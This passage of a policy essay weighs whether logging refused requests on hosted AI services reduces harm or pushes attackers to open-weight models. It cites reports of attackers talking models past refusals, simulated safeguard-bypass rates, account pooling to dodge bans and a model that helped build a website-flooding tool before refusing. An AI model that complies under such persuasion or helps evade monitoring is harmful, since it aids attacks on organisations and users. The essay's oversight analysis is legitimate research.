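| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Never |

All these values are illustrative. The fifth row implies that logging does less good at companies with strict filters, because effective refusals leave it less harm to prevent and each attacker it drives away gains more by leaving. Logging can prevent a lot of harm at companies whose refusals work badly, and attackers have little reason to leave them.

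### What attackers achieve on monitored services

The best evidence on s comes from attackers' own machines. Programming assistants such as Claude Code save a history of prompts on the user's computer, and some hackers have accidentally exposed theirs online. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analyses a collection of these files. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated methods, which suggests that s is high.

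Skill made a large difference to the results. One novice, who seemed to control almost 2,000 Android televisions, got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model started refusing only after it had built the basic tool. He then had to argue with it over every fix, so even a late refusal slowed him down.

Newer safeguards may do better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of simple ways to get around the safeguards on several models. The methods failed against Claude models with safeguards but worked 64 to 100 percent of the time against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic was comparing its own products with a competitor's, and the attacks were simulated, but s is probably still much lower for the newest protected models than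 for the ones in the Talos files.

The value of p depends on how quickly a company acts and whether the attacker comes back. If a campaign would have done steady harm for ten weeks and a ban ends it after seven, p is 0.3, or lower if the attacker returns under another name.

Anthropic seems not to have stopped the attackers quickly enough in one of the most serious cases in its September report. A hacking group whose methods match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Before Anthropic stopped it, the group had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Working out p for this case would require knowing what the group would have stolen next.

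Bans often fail to keep people out. The operator of the covert platform in the chikungunya case was back within days. Google reported in May 2026 that hacking groups linked to China were using software to register accounts in bulk and to pool accounts from several AI companies. A ban does little harm to such a group, and pooling also scatters its requests, which makes the log less useful. In October 2025, OpenAI described a likely Russian influence operation that had returned to ChatGPT, this time to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

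These cases suggest that p is modest for organised groups. But they are also evidence against the idea that monitoring drives attackers away, since groups that expected to be banned worked hard to stay.

### Whether attackers leave

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the user went quiet. About two weeks later, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

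After the refusal, the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, running on the operation's own computers, but OpenAI does not establish that either was used to plan this campaign. Hundreds of people worked on the wider operation, and some of them could have planned the campaign without AI.

The log did not drive this user away either. The user returned to a service that had a record of the refused plan and described the results there. OpenAI could then search for the campaign's hashtag on other sites, where it found only a few uses. This case therefore counts as displacement by refusal and adds nothing to d.

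The same is true of the clearest move to an uncensored model in the Talos files. A Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. When the first model pushed back, he spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. In at least one case, his AI agent copied an app's database, which held data on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

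Few of the hackers whose chat logs were collected seem to have switched to open-weight models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers at every skill level were using mostly closed models, whose makers don't release the weights. This is evidence against a mass switch, but the logs came largely from computers running assistants that depend on closed models, so hackers who had already switched to local models were less likely to appear.

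However, the security company ReliaQuest (2026) found members of criminal forums complaining to each other that the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT made their work unreliable. It reports that they now prefer uncensored open-weight models, even though they know these perform less well. Most of the reasons concern refusals and interrupted sessions, but one is privacy.

The most direct sign that attackers care about logging itself comes from advertising. Rapid7, another security company, describes underground AI services that promise buyers uncensored answers, privacy or "reduced logging". Sellers would probably not mention logging if no customer cared about it. However, many of these services run on a commercial model, so the seller can promise not to keep a log but can't control what the company that runs the model keeps.

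Other figures on uncensored models don't show how many attackers use them. ThreatDown (2026) counted 6,644 models advertised as free of guardrails on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Those downloads include repeat and automated ones, as well as downloads by novelists and researchers who are tired of refusals. In BI.ZONE's *Dark AI*, 22 percent of the posts studied are about uncensored models, which measures what attackers discuss rather than what they use. ThreatDown itself concludes that criminals increasingly rent access to the leading commercial models.

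ReliaQuest, Rapid7, ThreatDown and BI.ZONE all sell protection against cybercrime, so they benefit when the threat looks large. None of them reports how many attackers left because of logging. The observed cases fit a small d better than a large one, since the known departures mostly followed refusals and many banned groups came back. But almost none of this evidence would include an attacker who read a privacy policy and quietly left.

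The number may also grow. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that limited access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change tactics had kept many criminals from adopting AI, and that all three barriers were starting to fall.

### How good the alternative is

Several groups have estimated by how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap for hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), matched Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with closed models from the previous December and February. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, has newer estimates.

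| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

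The estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or in general ability, but none puts the gap above seven months. The tests have limits too. In one AISI test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model less than seven months older, but the network had no active defenders.

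The value of r depends on whether the older ability is enough for the job, so a gap in months doesn't translate directly into r. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examines an attack in which someone with little apparent skill gave vague instructions to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It argues that a locally run model such as Qwen 3.6 could now do the same work, and that "straightforward, workaday hacking" no longer needs the best models.

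An experiment with Firefox suggests that open-weight models can also do harder work. Mozilla publishes some Firefox security fixes before the updated version reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have had to load a web page. An r of 0.8 is therefore plausible for hacking, and it may be higher for attacks on small organisations that update their software slowly.

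Cost is unlikely to hold back a serious attacker. At advertised prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The prices for the two open-weight models, GLM and DeepSeek, are for their makers' own services, which could keep logs. Running a model privately costs more. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the software developer jyn (2026) estimated that running GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper and faster version, takes $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. That is affordable for a criminal business but probably not for a teenager who wants his classmates' passwords.

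Other kinds of misuse depend less on the model. In one Russian influence operation, OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single ChatGPT prompt. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with about 600,000 followers, while another got 57 from an account with 827, so the audience seems to have mattered far more than the text. The anti-Takaichi campaign did badly everywhere OpenAI looked, and on one art site none of its memes got more than 108 views. If a weaker model would serve propagandists about as well as ChatGPT does, r is close to s, and driving them away does little extra damage.

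People who plan violence need even less from a chatbot. If someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar moved to a local model, the main loss would be the chance that a reviewer would read the messages and call the police. With r equal to s, the formula simplifies to a reduction in harm of

s × p × (1 − d)

so logging becomes less useful as more people leave, but never does worse than no logging. That assumes a local model is no more encouraging than ChatGPT, which may be false for one that somebody has altered to agree with everything.

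### What happens when other crimes become riskier

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in streets, shops and car parks. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. Of the 574 observations of whether crime had moved, 26 percent showed displacement, while in 27 percent crime also fell outside the protected area. Where Guerette and Bowers could calculate the overall effect, they usually found that less crime was displaced than prevented.

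Whether offenders switch depends heavily on how hard the alternative is. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for motorcyclists without helmets, which made it risky to steal a motorcycle on impulse. In *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989), Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott found that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Most of the thieves apparently did not want a vehicle enough to learn to steal a car.

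Setting up a local model may discourage someone who uses a chatbot on a phone as much as having to learn to steal a car would, but a programmer with a powerful computer may be able to do it in an evening. The German result is therefore a better guide to casual misuse than to organised hacking.

Security cameras are similar to logging because they record people without physically stopping them. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras, compared with similar areas without them. The effect was larger where staff actively monitored the cameras. Researchers can check whether burglars have moved elsewhere by counting burglaries on nearby streets. They can't do the same check for logging, because nobody can count the requests attackers send to open-weight models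 on private computers.

The market for "booters", websites that sell attacks on other websites, is an even closer match. In *Booting the Booters*, Ben Collier and colleagues (2019) measured the number of attacks before and after police action. A coordinated American operation in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Buyers who lost one booter could have gone straight to another, but for a time many didn't. Open-weight models may be harder to disrupt, because police can seize a booter's website but can't recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

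### What warnings do

Logging can deter only people who know about it. The booter study also covers a campaign in which Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks stopped growing in the UK during the campaign but kept rising in the United States. The two countries may have differed in other ways, so randomised trials are stronger evidence.

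Jeremy Prichard and colleagues ran one such trial, published in 2024, with a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. They used this as a stand-in for child abuse material, which they could not ethically or legally offer. When 474 men aged 18 to 30 tried to visit, the system randomly sent each man straight to the front page or showed him one of three warnings first. About three-quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 35 to 47 percent of those who saw one.

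The warning about legal consequences had the largest effect, but messages that offered help also worked well. The interruption may therefore matter as much as the threat. A chatbot's refusal already interrupts the user, so a notice about logging might add much less than the trial suggests. The men in the trial were trying to reach legal material, and the researchers could not tell whether those who turned back found something similar elsewhere.

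*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (David Maimon and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which researchers set up computers for hackers to attack and showed some of the intruders a warning. The larger experiment recorded 3,768 intrusions on 502 computers. The number of intrusions did not fall, and the intruders who saw the warning did not leave at once, but their visits were shorter.

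Theodore Wilson and colleagues (2015) tested a surveillance banner, the closest thing in this research to a notice about logging. In the longer first visits, intruders who saw the banner were less likely to type any commands. They stayed, at least at first, but were more careful. If attackers on AI services react the same way, a notice would reduce the harm they do there but also leave investigators with less evidence.

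None of these trials measured how many people gave up for good. If a share g of attackers did so because of logging, the threshold in the model would rise to

d > (s × p + g × s × (1 − p)) / (r − s × (1 − p))

With the original illustrative values and g = 0.2, logging would raise harm only if more than about 22 percent of attackers moved to open-weight models. The previous threshold was 15 percent. A clear notice would probably increase both g and d, so a company couldn't assume that more publicity would reduce harm.

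### Who stays in the log

The share of attackers who leave can understate the share of potential harm that leaves with them. Suppose a service has 90 careless attackers and 10 capable ones who can each do ten times as much harm. If five of the capable ones leave because of logging, d is only 5 percent when the company counts people, but 26 percent when it counts the harm they could do. If everything else in the formula keeps its original value, total harm rises.

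That result depends on how well refusals work against capable attackers. Suppose these attackers achieve 0.7 on the hosted service because they are good at disguising what they want. Logging would cut that to 0.49 for those who stay, while those who switch to open-weight models would reach 0.8. If half of them switched, the average would be about 0.65, which is below 0.7, so logging would still reduce harm. Capable attackers have the skills to switch, but they may also gain the least from doing so.

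The cases partly support this. The suspected Russian spies could surely have run their own models, yet they used Claude at every stage of their work. The most advanced users in the Talos files also built their tools largely with commercial models. Anthropic concluded from a study of 832 banned accounts that dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise AI systems to work together, rather than by technical skill. If so, a company can't assume that everyone who stays is harmless.

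But each of these sources describes people who stayed and then got caught or made a mistake. If capable attackers did leave, the company's own figures would look reassuring. In the example, the capable share of attackers falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent, and a report based on the log might attribute that drop to the safeguards. A classifier trained on those records would also get better at recognising careless attackers and learn less and less about capable ones.

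Attackers who move from an AI company's service to an open-weight model may still leave records elsewhere. Talos could describe the Spanish-speaking attacker's work with the uncensored model because he had left records of it. Victims' networks, payment systems and social media companies also keep records, so investigators may lose the earliest warning but still have evidence of the attack.

### Lawful users who leave

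The model includes only harm by attackers, but logging can also drive away people with good reasons to ask sensitive questions. Some would censor themselves, and others would switch to an open-weight model run locally. AISI lists private use among the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital that objects to logging can set up an open-weight model for its pharmacists, but a student with a cheap laptop has to accept a weaker one or stop asking these questions.

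Lawful users are so numerous that even a small average loss to each can outweigh the benefit of logging. Suppose 5 percent of attackers leave and the other values stay at their original levels. Logging then reduces harm by about 0.06 for each attacker. If an unrestricted attacker would do $100,000 of damage on average, that saves about $6,000 per attacker. With 1,000 lawful users for every attacker, the saving is about $6 per lawful user. Logging would no longer be worthwhile if more than 2 percent of lawful users lost something worth $300, such as a tool they relied on at work.

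These figures are also invented, and some losses are hard to measure in dollars, such as when a frightened person decides not to ask about suicide. But the figures suggest that the case for logging is stronger for severe harms. If the average damage were $10 million, the same calculation would give $600 per lawful user.

### The missing test

No published study has compared attackers' behaviour on two versions of the same AI service, one with logging and one without. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule doesn't provide that comparison, because the models it covers also refuse more hacking requests than older models do.

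An AI company could test how users respond to being told that refused requests are logged, without changing what it stores. It could show a notice about the record to a random half of users after a refusal, then compare how many people in each group returned, reworded the request or closed their accounts over the next month. Reviewers who didn't know which group a user was in could judge which accounts were malicious.

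The company could not tell whether an attacker who did not return had given up, opened a new account or downloaded a model. But the trial would put a rough upper limit on how many people the notice drove away. If malicious users who saw the notice were only 4 percentage points less likely to return, d for that group could hardly be as high as 15 percent. The trial would not count attackers who knew about the log and left before the trial began.
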